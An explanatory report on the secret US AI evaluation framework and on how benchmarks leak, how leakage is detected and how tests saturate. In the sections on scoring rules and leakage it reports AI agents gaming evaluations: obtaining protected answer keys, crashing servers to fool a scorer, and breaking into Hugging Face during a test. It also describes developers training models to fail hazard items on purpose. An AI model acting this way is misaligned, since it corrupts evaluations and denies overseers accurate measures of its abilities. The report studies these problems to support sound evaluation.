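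The secrecy also worries smaller companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, and that some developers of open models fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling", according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praised the administration's efforts on AI but urged it to publish the framework.

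Another objection is that the NSA Director both sets the standard and judges models against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the relevant expertise to catch errors from outside. This slightly overstates the problem because, as the think tank IAPS points out, the Director must consult CISA and the White House's cyber and science advisers even on individual models. Those consulted may well notice mistakes, but they are inside the government and can only advise.

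CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, used to publish some of its own assessments, which outsiders could compare with official claims. In June, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* cited unnamed sources who said that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing while the government implemented the order. According to the Associated Press, Congress started asking about the halt in August, which some reports give as the date of the halt itself. The centre was still not publishing in November, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and perhaps more money.

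Protect Democracy's lawsuit has revealed very little. The government released 132 pages in September with almost everything redacted, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The pages showed little beyond the involvement of two White House technology officials. On October 30, the government refused to release another 60 pages, despite an agreement the two sides had made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

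In that refusal, which Bot Mutiny quotes, the administration claimed that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny also reports that 28 of the 30 records were messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government says it derived those names from confidential customer lists. This seems a fair reason to withhold the names, since companies might otherwise stop supplying the lists. That reason doesn't apply to the seven-page framework, which the government is withholding partly on the grounds that it is classified. The framework may describe security arrangements that would help a thief, but the steps of an appeal, if there are any, seem unlikely to need secrecy. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds as of early November.

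### Ways to check a secret test

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

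The centres would be less independent of the NSA, because it is part of the department that would appoint them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new centre of this kind to serve the Commerce Department. That centre would avoid the problem, but it would have to be built first.

How much the assessors find also depends on their methods. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body, distinguishes confirming how someone else did a test from applying independent methods. Assessors who only confirmed the ministry's procedure might establish that it ran all 200 items and added up the points correctly, yet miss the 10 wrong answers in the key. To find those, they would have to solve items themselves before looking at the key. If they solved 50 randomly chosen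 items without error, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer, and could then insist on a review of the rest.

The ministry could also publish how many items the test has, how many of them are related, and what share a second reviewer found faulty. It could list each item by code number with the results of several public models, so that outsiders could look for items that strong models fail and weak ones pass. De Mooy would add yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. These statistics would reveal little that helps an attacker, but outsiders would have to trust that they were accurate.

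Releasing retired items would let outsiders check the content. Epoch has made 12 of the 338 FrontierMath problems public, which is enough to show what the problems are like but too few to measure an error rate. If 5% of a benchmark's items are faulty, a random sample of 12 will contain no faulty items 54% of the time. The ministry would have to release more than 12 and choose them at random, because otherwise it could pick its best. It would also have to hold back items about real flaws until those flaws were fixed, and replace every item it released, because developers could train on them.

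A cryptographic commitment deals with a different worry, that officials might change the items or the threshold after seeing a score. As in TRUCE, the platform for private benchmarks, the owner commits to something without revealing it. A simple version works like this:

1. Before the test, the ministry puts each item, with its answer, in a separate file. It puts the scoring rule and the threshold in another.
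2. It adds a long random string to each file. Without this, anyone could try every threshold from 0 to 100 in the next step and see which one matched.
3. It runs each file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short code. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code, or to recover the file from it.
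4. It publishes the codes, with the date, and then runs the test.
5. Later, it gives the files and random strings to an authorized checker, who recomputes the codes and compares them with the published ones.

If the ministry committed to a threshold of 70 and later claimed it was 73, the codes wouldn't match. The threshold could stay secret from everyone except the checker. Because each item has its own code, the ministry could also release a retired item with its random string, and anyone could then confirm that it had been on the test.

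The commitment would not show that the items were good, since an item with a wrong recorded answer still produces a valid code. It also would not prove that the ministry had used those items on the right model. The ministry must also publish only one set of codes per test, because otherwise it could commit to several thresholds and later reveal the convenient one.

All of this takes few resources, but someone needs the power to demand the files. Hickok notes that the order gives no role to the Government Accountability Office and requires no unclassified summary for Congress, so Congress would probably have to create that power.

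## How a secret benchmark leaks

The ministry's published codes can prove that it kept the same items and threshold throughout, but not that nobody else has seen them. Leakage is any flow of information about a test to the model or its developer, and it can happen without anyone stealing a file or breaking a promise.

### What can escape

The worst leak gives the developer both the items and their answers. If the developer of model A had the ministry's 200 flawed programs and the line number of each flaw, it could train the model to repeat those numbers. The model might then get all 200 right with no skill at finding flaws. A developer can also train on the items by accident, when they or close copies end up in the training data. Researchers call this contamination.

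A developer that has the items without the answers must work out the answers itself. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI was to receive the statements of 50 problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but not their solutions. Withholding solutions protects a benchmark well when a problem takes a specialist days to solve. It would protect the ministry less, because a few good engineers with no deadline could probably find most of the flaws and write their own answer key.

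Close paraphrases are harder to guard against. Someone who remembers one of the programs could rebuild it with different variable names and the flaw on line 230 instead of line 212. A model trained on the copy learns the trick behind the original, even though a search for matching text would find nothing.

The mildest leak reveals only the topic and format. If the developer learns that every program runs a web server, it can train the model on web servers, and the score will overstate what the model can do with other software. Leaking the format alone does little harm and can make the score more accurate. In the earlier example, Model B lost eight items because the scoring program couldn't read its answers. The ministry would have had a better estimate of the model's skill if the developer had known the required answer format.

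### Where preparation ends

Developers train their models on a lot of material about software security, which a ministry that wants a good tool should welcome. So the ministry needs a way to tell this general preparation from leakage of the benchmark itself.

CAISI, the US testing centre, treats an agent's solution as contaminated if the agent used information it found during the test that goes beyond both what the evaluators intended and what the realistic setting would offer. NIST's *Background*, a companion page, adds that the evaluator's intent is what matters for the measurement, whether or not the model understood that it was doing something wrong. The same idea works for training. Training that helps the model as much with fresh programs as with the 200 on the test is preparation, but if it helps more with those 200, information about the test has leaked.

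Suppose the ministry wrote its items from a public manual of common programming mistakes. A developer that trains its model on the whole manual is preparing it for real software, where the same mistakes occur. But if the ministry copied the manual's worked examples into the test, the model has trained on some of the items and their answers. That is the fault of the item writers, not the developer. An intermediate case is a developer that hears the ministry used only chapter 7 and trains only on that chapter. Its model learns something useful, but the score no longer shows how well the model handles the mistakes in the rest of the manual.

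MedChemBench is a harder case because its answers could leak through published sources even if nobody ever disclosed the problems. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes it as 99 problems drawn from 117 published papers and patents. In most of them, the model gets what the researchers knew at some point in their work and has to reason from there, for example by predicting how related compounds behaved in later experiments. Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026) reports that OpenAI can't rule out that its models had already seen the sources. A chemist at that point in the project couldn't have looked up the later results, so a model that remembers them has an unfair advantage, though one that only learned general chemistry from the same papers does not.

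Some evidence suggests that the models' scores don't come only from memorized results. According to Infobae, GPT-6 Astra earned 95.4% of the credit for reconstructing molecules but only about half for choosing compounds and predicting measurements, where having memorized the papers would help most.

Another approach is to use only recent sources. Scale AI's *SciPredict* tests whether models can predict the results of experiments reported in papers that first appeared online after March 31, 2025. This works for models whose training data ends before that date, but a model trained in 2026 may have had all of the papers in its data.

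The line between preparation and leakage also depends on the purpose of the test. If an agent in a hazard test finds a published method of attacking a real product, the ministry may want to count the result, because a criminal's agent could find the method too. Finding someone's solution to a practice puzzle shows only that the agent can look up puzzle solutions.

### Publication and web scraping

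The oldest route is publication, where somebody puts the items online and a developer's web crawler collects them. GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems, is an early example. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, wrote a fresh equivalent called GSM1k and compared models' scores on the two. Scale AI's *Advancing safe and reliable AI* reports that the Phi and Mistral models and some Llama models seemed to have overfitted GSM8k, meaning they had learned its particular questions better than the underlying mathematics. The Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no sign of this. These models are now old, but the comparison suggests that publication spoils a test more for some models than for others.

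Classification prevents this kind of leak about as well as any law can, but it can't protect the facts behind an item. If one of the ministry's programs contains a real flaw from hospital software, an independent researcher may discover the same flaw next year and publish it. The answer is then public, although the item is still secret. The ministry would have to watch for such publications and retire the affected items, or use only flaws it had invented.

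### The developer's logs

A benchmark can also leak each time someone uses it, because a closed model normally runs on its developer's servers. DualChem, which Scale developed with CAISSI (the current name of the US testing centre), shows how hard this is to avoid. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and that the key was to make something the models had never seen and to hold the data out.

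Scale has run roughly 30 frontier models on DualChem. On average they answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67%. FedScoop's article doesn't explain how Scale got access to the models or whether it has released any of the questions. If Scale used ordinary accounts for the closed models, the first run sent all 600 questions to the developers' servers in readable form, and the questions were no longer unseen after that.

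Scale AI may have used a safer arrangement. When the partnership began in 2025, its *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* described a plan for developers to volunteer their models for testing and share the results with government institutes. Developers who agreed to a test could also have agreed to delete the logs. Even with ordinary accounts, they would have received the questions without Scale's answers, and someone would have had to find the questions among a very large number of other requests. That is easier if they all come from one testing company's account, but there is no sign that any developer has searched for them.

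Classification almost completely prevents leaks through ordinary commercial servers, because classified questions can't be sent to them. But without those servers, the ministry would struggle to test 30 models. Protected hardware might eventually let it test more of them, though every score it reports would still reveal a little about the questions.

### People with access

Anyone who writes, checks or pays for a benchmark's items may pass them on. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, got access to problems by contract. In December 2024, it announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on the benchmark, when the previous best was 2.0%. In January 2025, after complaints about the benchmark's funding, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had the statements and solutions for all but the 50 held-out ones.

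Epoch could test any company's model on the problems, but it couldn't share them with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. So OpenAI, one of the companies being compared, had most of the problems and could decide whether its rivals got them.

OpenAI had a "verbal agreement" not to train on the problems, according to Epoch's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu, whom *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) quotes. I know of no 

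evidence that OpenAI broke it. But a developer can benefit from having a test without training on it, for example by trying several versions of a model and releasing the one that does best. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the forum post that drew attention to the matter, claims that OpenAI used the problems for "validation", which could mean something like this. Its author had heard this second-hand, so it is weak evidence.

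The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* relays the post's claim that more than 60 mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about OpenAI's role. They had signed non-disclosure agreements about the problems, though they had little to gain from a leak, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it, but could have told them that an AI company was paying. OpenAI had the most to gain from a leak, but was covered only by a spoken promise.

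A classified benchmark would be much better protected here, because a company that paid for the items wouldn't be entitled to see them. But classification probably closes this route less completely than the others, because people remember what they worked on. An item writer who leaves the ministry for a job with a developer can't lawfully describe the programs, but still knows that most of them were web servers. If the writer then suggests more practice on web servers, a prosecutor would find it very hard to prove where the idea came from. A contractor that writes tests for the government and also sells services to developers has the same problem continually.

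The ministry can limit the damage from a leak by dividing up the writing. If 20 people write ten programs each and never see each other's, one careless writer exposes 5% of the test. The reviewers and the people who run the test will still see more than that.

### Answers and scoring rules found during the test

An agent with tools may find the answers during the test, even if its developer has never seen them. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this on six public sets of medical questions, using agents that search the web for many steps before they answer. They distinguished three levels of leakage. In the mildest, the search results only point to sites that host the benchmark or old exam questions. In the next, the agent opens a page with the text of the question. In the most serious, the page also has the answer.

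Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments with an agent called Tongyi Deep Research. It found explicit answers for about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, but for only 3 of the 149 questions they took from a newer and harder test, Humanity's Last Exam. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was right 19% of the time just before it found a page with the answer, and 79% just afterwards. The 19% is low partly because they counted a step with no answer yet as wrong. Finding a page with the question but not the answer didn't reliably help.

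They conclude that search-time leakage can inflate scores by up to 4%. This figure seems to come from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 for which its searches brought up no suspicious sites. The lower score may instead mean that those 77 questions were harder. The three questions with explicit answers can account for at most 2 points of the difference.

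Leaks can also be common without making much difference. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical set, MedQA. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, which left little room for the leaked answers to help. Anthropic found a similarly small effect when it rechecked Claude Opus 4.6's result on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. It reran 11 questions that the model had solved in unintended ways, this time with the leaks removed. The model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In one case, however, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and obtained the protected answers to all 1,266 questions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*.

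An agent taking a classified test on a sealed network can't reach the public internet, but it can still find whatever the evaluators put inside. Valyu, another of the agents that Wang and colleagues tried, seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, a library of medical research. It found no leaked answers for the MedQA questions, but on a test made from PubMed articles it found them 78% of the time. If the ministry let the model search a copy of its archive during the summarising test, and the archive contained the approved summaries of the 200 old reports, the model could look them up. CAISI's agents once found an answer in a configuration file that its staff had accidentally left within reach.

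The scoring rule can also leak, or a model may guess it, and keeping the tasks secret doesn't stop the model from exploiting it. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's records for cases in which a model had succeeded by cheating. On Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, models had looked up solutions online in at least 0.3% of the records. On an internal test of 15 tasks, some of them private, models had cheated in at least 4.8%. They had crudely knocked out the target server instead of using the flaw they were supposed to exploit, and this worked because the scoring program checked only whether the server was down.

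The scorer was also central to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, during a hacking evaluation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Many of them had tasks that, by mistake, could not be solved honestly. The ministry therefore needs to keep both the scoring program and the answers out of the agent's reach, and to check that its items can be solved.

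More than one developer's models behave this way. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model checked sometimes tried to cheat on the institute's hacking tests, including by searching for solutions online. Many of these attempts would have failed. The institute reads the transcripts by hand before it publishes a result, and believes that no successful cheating has got past this review.

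### Which way the harm runs

On a fitness test, leakage usually raises the score and causes false passes. Suppose the pass mark is 180 out of 200, and one writer's ten programs reach the developer with their answers. A model with a true accuracy of 88% now gets those ten right and needs 170 of the other 190. Its chance of a false pass rises from 23% to 31%.

If the ministry uses the same items and mark as a hazard test, the same leak causes false alarms, and the ministry needlessly stops the 88% model 31% of the time. A developer wouldn't want this leak, but it could happen by accident, through scraped training data or an agent that looks up answers. The AI Security Institute warns that cheating can make evaluations overstate a model's abilities.

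A developer that wants to clear the hazard test can also use the leak by training its model to fail on those ten programs. A model with a true rate of 92% would then score below the mark about 90% of the time instead of 12%, the same as when ten answers in the key were wrong. Failing the ten items changes the score far more than knowing their answers, because a strong model would have got about nine of them right anyway. Failing them all lowers its score by nine points, while knowing the answers raises the 88% model's score by only about one. With a pass mark near 50%, the two effects would be roughly equal.

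A developer that finds test questions in its logs might add them to its training examples in good faith, since teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is ordinary safety work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used two kinds of chemistry test, one where higher accuracy means more risk and one where a higher refusal rate means safer behaviour. One small model in that study, Qwen-2.5-7b-instruct, refused only 31.1% of the questions on SOSBench-Chemistry, a test of the second kind. Training it to refuse those exact questions could bring the figure close to 100%, but a criminal who worded a request differently might still get an answer.

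DualChem would be open to the same problem. Scale found that models usually answered DualChem's questions even when they recognized that the information might be misused. In response, a developer could teach its model to weigh risks and benefits better, or just train it to refuse the 600 questions. The model's refusal rate on DualChem could be the same either way. To tell the difference, the government would need similar questions that had never passed through the developer's servers.

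## How leakage is detected and how much it changes a score

Suppose a model has a true rate of p and knows the answers to a fraction f of the items. It gets those right and solves the others at its usual rate, so its expected score is

f + (1 − f) × p = p + f(1 − p)

In the 200-item fitness test, a model with a true rate of 88% is 2 points short of the 90% mark. A leaked answer helps only on an item the model would have missed, so to close that gap the leaked fraction f has to be 0.02 ÷ 0.12, or one item in six. With 33 leaked answers, the model's chance of passing rises from 23% to more than half. A weaker model gains more from the same leak but starts further from the mark. At a true rate of 60%, those 33 answers add almost 7 points, and the model would need three quarters of all the answers to reach 90%.

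On a hazard test, a developer might train its model to fail the leaked items, which gives an expected score of p(1 − f). The same 33 items would then lower a 92% model's score by 15 points.

The first formula assumes perfect recall. If the model remembers a leaked answer only a fraction r of the time and otherwise solves the item as usual, the gain shrinks to f × r × (1 − p). The ministry therefore has to find out both whether items leaked and how much the leak helped. Most detection methods address only the first question.

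### Searching the training data

A developer can check for leakage by splitting each test item into short runs of words, perhaps 13 at a time, and searching its own training data for identical runs. This requires the items and the data to be in the same place. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) notes that exact matching misses paraphrases, translations and other altered copies. Exact matching can also raise false alarms, because an item that quotes a well-known text will match every copy of that text.

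Anthropic ran such a search for its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. One public test in that report, CharXiv Reasoning, asks about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic had filtered the test's images out of the training data, but when it searched the training text for distinctive answers, it found that most of the question-answer pairs were still in it.

Test writers can make leaks easier to find by putting a long random string, known as a canary string, in every file. Developers who cooperate throw out any document that contains the string, and OpenAI recommends that they do so strictly. An outsider can also check a finished model by generating 999 other random strings in the same way and measuring the probability the model assigns to each of the 1,000. If the model was not trained on the planted string, that string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. The ministry could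 put a different string in each copy of its test, so that a match would also show whose copy leaked. But anyone who retypes an item, or copies the program without its header, removes the string.

A false entry in the answer key is harder to strip out. The ministry could deliberately record the wrong line number for a few programs that don't count towards the score. A model that gives the false answer on several of these has almost certainly learned from the key, though this method won't catch a developer that worked out its own answers.

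OpenAI noticed something similar in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs it later audited, when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter missing from the task description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. The release notes aren't part of the benchmark, so in this case the model may have learned the published fix without training on the test.

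### Questioning the model

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a check that doesn't need the training data. The order of the items in a test usually means nothing, so a model that has never seen the file should have no preference for the original order. The basic version works like this:

1. The author shuffles the items once, when writing the test, and keeps that order in every copy.
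2. The evaluator measures how probable the model finds the whole file in that order.
3. The evaluator shuffles the items 99 times and measures each new order.
4. If the original order is more probable than all 99 others, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 100.

A more sensitive version of the test cuts the file into about 50 pieces, shuffles within each piece, and checks whether the model assigns the original order a higher probability, on average, than the shuffled orders. Oren's team tried it on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, after planting ten test sets in its training data. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least 10 times in the data and none of the three that appeared once. When they ran it on well-known open models and eight public tests, they found little sign of contamination.

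A positive result is unusually strong evidence of leakage, because the method limits how often a false alarm can occur. A negative result means much less, because the method can't detect training on paraphrases or on the items in a different order. The method also requires the probabilities the model assigns to a text. The ministry can get these if it has the weights, but not every commercial service provides them.

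Another approach is to give the model a fragment of an item and see whether it can supply the rest. OpenAI found this way that three models could reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified. It used GPT-5 to prompt them about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the official repair, so in the most serious cases another model checked that its prompts hadn't revealed too much. For one task, Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task ID as a hint. Often, though, somebody has to judge whether the missing part was guessable, since a software bug, for example, may have one obvious repair. A model may also have learned from an item without being able to reproduce it.

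To check for leakage, the ministry could show a model the first 20 lines of a program and ask for the line number of a flaw further down, which a model that has never seen the program can only guess.

Anthropic ran a similar test with BrowseComp, which measures how well a model finds obscure facts online. Without search tools or thinking time, Mythos Preview still got 24.0% right. Some of those answers came with long chains of deduction, so the company considers the 15.1% it found among short replies a better upper limit on memorization. With its tools, the model scored 86.9%. If it had memorized 15.1% of the answers, and those questions were otherwise no easier than the rest, its true rate under the leakage formula would be (0.869 − 0.151) ÷ (1 − 0.151), or 84.6%, and memorization would account for only about 2 points of its score.

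Statistical methods look for fainter signs of familiarity, such as how well a model predicts each word of an item. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three of them on 25 models and got the right verdict in only 201 of 335 cases, or 60%:

- LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect items with similar ones that the model has definitely not seen.
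- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference has another model write the comparison items.
- CoDeC shows the model one item before another from the same test. This usually makes the second easier to predict, but it may not help a model that has already trained on the test.

In one experiment with 32 verdicts, half of them on data the models had trained on, LLM Dataset Inference got 28 right and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference got 12. CoDeC got 16, because it flagged everything as training data. LLM Dataset Inference raised false alarms, however, when the comparison items differed in style or subject from the suspect ones. Zarzecki and colleagues used at least 1,000 texts on each side for that method's final comparison, far more than the ministry's 200 programs.

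Later training can also hide the traces of leakage. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detection methods on models that reason in writing before they answer. The methods became less effective or did little better than chance, even though the models' scores were still inflated. A clean result from these methods therefore can't rule out leakage, especially when the developer has a reason to hide it.

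### Comparing scores on old and new items

Comparing scores gives more direct evidence of how much a leak helped. If a model does much better on items published before its training data ends than on later ones, the earlier items may have leaked. This comparison is valid only if the evaluator knows the true end date of the training data and the later items are no harder.

A good score on items published after a model's training data ends is reassuring, even without a comparison to earlier items. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after the end of Mythos Preview's training data, and Anthropic reports a score of 97.6% on its six problems, though two of the three models that judged the proofs were the company's own. The ministry's items have no publication date, but the ministry could compare a model's scores on two sets of items, those it had run on the developer's servers before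 the developer trained the model and those it wrote afterwards.

A twin test depends less on dates. It compares a model's scores on the old items with its scores on new ones written to match them as closely as possible. If the model does clearly better on the old items, they have probably leaked into its training data. The classic example is GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to the school mathematics test GSM8k. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 2,108 problems without help from language models. They discarded any problem on which a second person got a different answer, and after further checks kept 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8k.

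Three tests compared the new problems with the old ones from GSM8k. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two early language models that couldn't have trained on GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

Models that had overfitted GSM8k scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. For a model that scores about 80%, the standard error of the difference between its two scores is 1.6 points, so chance might explain a drop of 2 or 3 points but can't plausibly explain one of 8. Phi-2 dropped by 6 points but still solved over half of the new GSM1k problems, so it had learned some mathematics despite overfitting.

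Zhang and colleagues doubt that contamination explains every gap. One of the most overfitted models showed relatively little sign of having been trained on GSM8k's text. Its developers may have trained it on very similar problems, or picked the version that did best on GSM8k. A twin test therefore measures how far a score overstates a model's ability on similar items, whatever the cause, and the ministry needs that figure.

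Anthropic tested how much CharXiv's presence in the training data affected scores by rewriting 100 items by hand so that the right answer changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competitors all scored higher on the rewritten items, which suggests that the contamination had little effect. But with 100 items, a gap of a few points could be due to chance, and if the new versions were slightly easier, they would hide a small effect. Anthropic left another test, MMMU-Pro, out of its report because it couldn't write fair equivalents for most of the questions.

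### How much exposure changes a score

Researchers can measure how much a leak changes a score by deliberately adding test problems to a model's training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on data that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. With up to 10 copies, the models did about as badly as with none, but at around 100 copies their scores rose sharply. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorized the text without learning useful mathematics from it.

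Training on more fresh data weakened the effect of leaked questions. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated an earlier contamination experiment, also found that models largely forgot the leaked questions as training went on, although the effect of 144 repetitions was still measurable at the end. However, the largest model that Schaeffer and colleagues trained had only 344 million parameters, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

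Singh planted a different kind of leak in larger models. Each of 2,048 programming tasks offered four possible values, and only a secret table showed which one was right, so a model without the table could only guess. For each of two models, Singh trained two add-ons on SQL database tasks and two on Python tasks. Within each pair, one add-on learned the table's entries for half of the tasks and the other learned the rest, so for every task one version of the model had seen the entry and one had not.

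Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points from a baseline of about 25%. With f = 1 and p = 0.25, the formula gives an r of only 4% to 14%, even though the training repeated each secret 64 times. Singh also scaled the add-ons down for the test, which probably weakened the effect, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a determined developer could achieve. Unlike the gain on MATH, this gain remained when the tasks were reworded, probably because they still depended on the same secret.

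Estimates for commercial models are less certain because outsiders can't see the training data. Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, used text matching on 513 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. He judged 13.8% of them contaminated and estimated that this raised scores by 3 to 5 points, depending on the subject. That seems high for a strong model. A model that would otherwise score 85% would gain about 2 points overall by answering every contaminated question correctly, though the contaminated share was larger in some subjects.

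An accidental leak of one or two copies of the test items early in training probably changes a score very little, but a developer can change it a lot by deliberately training on the items repeatedly and late in training.

### A twin for a classified test

The ministry would struggle to use several of these methods. To search the training data, either the ministry must give the developer the secret items, or the developer must give the ministry the data, which is one of its most valuable assets. They could compare hashes of short runs of text instead, but this would still miss paraphrases, and matches on common lines of code would tell the developer something about the items. Questioning the model also reveals parts of the items unless the ministry runs the model on its own machines.

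A twin test is more practical. The ministry writes 400 programs in one batch and randomly splits them in half. It uses the first half for tests at developers' sites and never sends the second half to any developer's servers. When it has a copy of a model on its own machines, it runs both halves there with the same tools and settings.

The random split makes the halves equally hard, apart from chance differences, whereas GSM1k required careful matching to achieve equal difficulty. Testing closed models also meant sending GSM1k to their developers, and a small number of finished problems were kept back in case the rest leaked.

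A twin test detects only leaks that affect one half more than the other. If the developer has heard that all the programs are web servers, the model will score too high on both halves and the gap between them will be zero.

The ministry also needs a lot of items. The standard error of the gap between two halves of n items each is

√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the model's expected scores on the two halves. If leakage has raised the score on the first half from 85% to 90%, then with 200 items in each half the standard error is 3.3 points. By the usual 5% standard, the ministry can call a gap real only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, or 6.5 points, so it would miss this leak about two times in three. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the true gap must be 2.8 standard errors, which requires

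n = 2.8² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

items in each half. The same calculation for other leaks that bring a model to 90% gives:

| True rate | Score on the leaked half | Share of answers leaked | Items needed in each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 90% | 17% | about 3,800 |
| 85% | 90% | 33% | about 680 |
| 80% | 90% | 50% | about 200 |

Adding fresh items to the second half can't make up for having too few in the first. If the first half has only 200 items, the chance of detecting the five-point gap is at most 65%, however many fresh items the second half contains.

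Matched pairs help more. The ministry can hide the same kind of flaw in two different programs and put one in each half. A model will tend to get both right or both wrong, which removes some of the noise. If it gets only the leaked program right in 8% of pairs and only the fresh one right in 3%, the ministry needs about 340 pairs to detect the five-point gap. But if the two programs are too alike, a leak of one will help with the other, as the reworded tasks in *LeakScale* suggest.

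Deliberate failure on a hazard test is much easier to detect. The 92% model that fails 33 leaked items has an expected gap of 15 points between the halves, which a test with 200 items in each half would almost certainly detect. A developer could avoid this by making the model worse at the whole subject, but the model would lose a skill the developer might want to sell.

The ministry has little chance of detecting the 33 leaked answers that would raise a model's score on the fitness test from 88% to the pass mark. It would do better to base its decision on the second half of the test alone, which a leak confined to the first half can't affect. If it ever has to run the second half on a developer's servers, it will need to write a third set of questions.

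## What happens when models reach the top of the test

Keeping test items secret doesn't stop models from getting better at them. The ministry could lock its 200 flawed programs in a safe and still see scores rise from 60% to 99% over a few years, because newer models are better at finding flaws. A test is saturated when models score so high that evaluators can no longer use it to tell them apart. People use the word for at least three situations:

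- Scores are close to the maximum. Five models each get between 196 and 199 of the 200 items, and the ministry can't say which is best.
- The tasks are too short or too easy to measure the ability that matters. A model that finds every flaw in a 100-line program may or may not be able to break into a company's network.
- Every model on offer is above the pass mark. With a mark of 180, models that score 184 and 197 get the same decision, although their scores are clearly different.

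METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has had trouble with tasks that are too short. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In May 2026 it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To find the halfway point, an evaluator needs tasks long enough that the model fails many of them. Without those, a horizon of 20 hours can look much the same as one of 60.

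Contamination also produces high scores, but a contaminated model does worse on new items of the same kind, while a model that is too capable for the test gets 99% on those too.

### Whether a saturated test is useless

David Slater co-founded Armadin, a company that uses AI agents to find weaknesses in its customers' systems by attacking them. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, he says Armadin had concluded by the last quarter of 2025 that public cybersecurity benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless". Its agents had surpassed all of them within four weeks, with some additional training and human expertise. Armadin sells an alternative to such benchmarks, but other evidence is consistent with Slater's account. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag challenges,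 which are staged hacking puzzles, rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025.

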